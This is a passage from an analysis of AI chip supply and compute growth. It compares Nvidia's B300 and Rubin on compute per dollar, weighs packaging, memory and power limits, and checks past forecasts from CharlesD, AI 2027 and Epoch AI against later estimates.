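The August figures, combined with earlier estimates of computing power per gigawatt, show what customers get for their money as they move to Rubin. Nvidia's planned site in Ohio would have about 353,000 Rubins per gigawatt, each with the computing power of 8.8 H100s at 8-bit precision and 4 at 16-bit precision.

| | B300 | Rubin, at 8 bits | Rubin, at 16 bits |
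|---|---:|---:|---:|
| H100-equivalents per gigawatt | 1.12 million | 3.1 million | 1.4 million |
| Nvidia revenue per gigawatt | $25 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| H100-equivalents per $1 million | 45 | 78 | 36 |

Rubin gives customers about 70% more computing power per dollar than the B300 by the standard 8-bit measure, but 20% less at 16 bits.

These numbers can go back into the growth identity. Suppose that Rubin provides 15% of Nvidia's Data Center revenue in fiscal 2027 and 80% in fiscal 2028, with Blackwell making up the rest. The average computing power per $1 million would rise from 50 to 71 H100-equivalents at 8 bits, and fall from 44 to 38 at 16 bits:

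8-bit: 1.75 × 71 ÷ 50 = 2.5-fold growth

16-bit: 1.75 × 38 ÷ 44 = 1.5-fold growth

So the falling-price and rising-price cases at the start of this section could both occur in the same year, depending on the number format. If the August figures include cooling, the B300 looks worse by comparison, and growth would be about 2.8-fold at 8 bits and 1.7-fold at 16 bits.

The calculation doesn't separately adjust for the price increases due in fiscal 2028. Kress says Nvidia has already passed some of its suppliers' higher prices on to Rubin buyers, so the $40 billion probably includes part of those increases. A further 15% price rise would cut the 8-bit result from 2.5 to about 2.2.

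### What the factories can make

Packaging and memory capacity provide a check that doesn't depend on Nvidia's revenue or prices.

**Packaging.** Analysts measure TSMC's packaging capacity in wafers, the 30-centimetre discs on which it assembles the packages:

packages = wafers × packages per wafer × share that work

TSMC roughly doubled its packaging capacity in both 2024 and 2025. Analysts put it at 75,000 to 80,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to perhaps 120,000 or more by the end of 2026. In mid-2025, Morgan Stanley expected Nvidia to take nearly 600,000 wafers in 2026, about 60% of the world's supply. Only about 16 of the large Blackwell packages fit on a wafer, which gives an upper limit of 9.5 million packages.

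The revenue method gives a lower number, which is consistent with the packaging limit. Nvidia's compute revenue for fiscal 2027 will be about $315 billion if networking keeps its July share. That would pay for about 7 million chips if every one were a B300 at $43,200, but the real number is lower because Rubins cost more. The two methods differ by more than 2 million chips, so the packaging limit is too loose to show which price estimate is right.

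The limit also changes with the product because larger packages take up more of each wafer, so 10% more wafers may not yield 10% more chips. An estimate based on TSMC alone may also become too low. In November, Nvidia announced a partnership with SPIL for advanced packaging and disclosed an agreement with Amkor, another packaging company.

Memory supply looks tighter. MarketBeat's *Micron Technology Sees Tighter Memory Supply Through 2028, Plans Buyback Restart* reports that Micron, one of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, expects its overall supply to grow by a little over 20% in each of 2027 and 2028. New factory space will open in the middle of both years, but production there will grow gradually. Newer generations of high-bandwidth memory also need more wafers for the same capacity.

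Nvidia's revenue could grow 75% with a much smaller increase in chips, because each Rubin brings in about twice as much revenue as a B300. The August figures imply about $56,000 per B300 and $113,000 per Rubin, including each chip's share of the rest of the system. Assuming the same shift from Blackwell to Rubin as before, Nvidia would need to sell only about 13% more packages, or about 26% more if its gigawatts include cooling. Growth of 20% falls within that range.

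The B300 and Rubin each carry 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, so Nvidia's memory needs would grow by about the same percentages. Nvidia can also outbid other buyers, such as phone makers, and memory companies can switch some production from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory. On these numbers, a memory shortage would limit the number of chips much more than their total rated speed, because each Rubin does 3.5 times as many 8-bit operations per second as a B300 with the same amount of memory.

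Power is a looser constraint for now. The assumed mix implies around 19 gigawatts of Nvidia systems in fiscal 2028, up from about 15 the year before. Kress told Arcuri that data-centre capacity for 2027 and part of 2028 was largely in line with plans.

### How published forecasts have done

Several people have combined inputs like these into forecasts of total computing power, and enough time has passed to check some of them.

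In late 2024, LessWrong user CharlesD estimated how much computing power the largest AI companies would have by the end of 2025, using revenue forecasts, Nvidia's customer disclosures and press reports. The post, *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players for 2024/5*, assumed that Nvidia would sell about 5 million Blackwells and 2 million Hoppers in 2025.

That was too many. Huang put the number at 3 million Blackwell packages by late October, and Nvidia's revenue over the next two months implies fewer than 4 million for the year. Blackwell's early problems probably explain some of the shortfall.

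The forecasts for individual companies were closer to later estimates. CharlesD forecast 550,000 to 1 million H100-equivalents for xAI, and Epoch AI later estimated 640,000. For Google, the forecast was 3.5 to 4.2 million. Epoch AI now estimates that Google had received 4.98 million and was running 3.42 million, so the forecast was too low if it was meant to count all chips received, but about right if it was meant to count only those running.

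Romeo Dean's compute forecast for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, started from 10 million H100-equivalents worldwide in March 2025. Dean assumed that the number of chips produced would grow 1.65-fold a year and their efficiency 1.35-fold. Together, these give growth of about 2.25-fold a year and 100 million H100-equivalents by December 2027.

| Date | Dean's path | Estimate from Epoch AI's data |
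|---|---:|---:|
| End of 2025 | 18 million | 20 million |
| Mid-2026 | 28 million | 31 million |

The forecast has been about 10% too low, which is very good for a quantity that nearly tripled and well within the uncertainty of the estimates used to check it. If the stock keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will reach 100 million around October 2027, two months earlier than forecast. But this agreement is only weak evidence that each of Dean's two assumptions was right.

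In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the future supply of AI chips from how fast TSMC and the memory makers could expand. It assumed that production of AI chips would grow by 30 to 100% a year, and concluded that there would be enough capacity for about 100 million H100-equivalents for AI training by 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million.

This now looks cautious. The world total is on course to pass 100 million in 2027, and even if only half went to training, training would reach 100 million about nine months later, in mid-2028.

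Extending the current trend to 2030 gives an equally doubtful forecast, though this one is probably too high. Growth of 2.5-fold a year from mid-2026 would give about 1.9 billion H100-equivalents by the end of the decade. At Rubin's 3.1 million per gigawatt, they would need around 600 gigawatts, close to half of all the generating capacity in the United States. More efficient chips would reduce the power needed, and the next number format might again inflate the total of H100-equivalents. But a forecaster who expects the trend to last that long has to explain where the power and memory will come from, and neither guidance nor order books extend far enough ahead to help.
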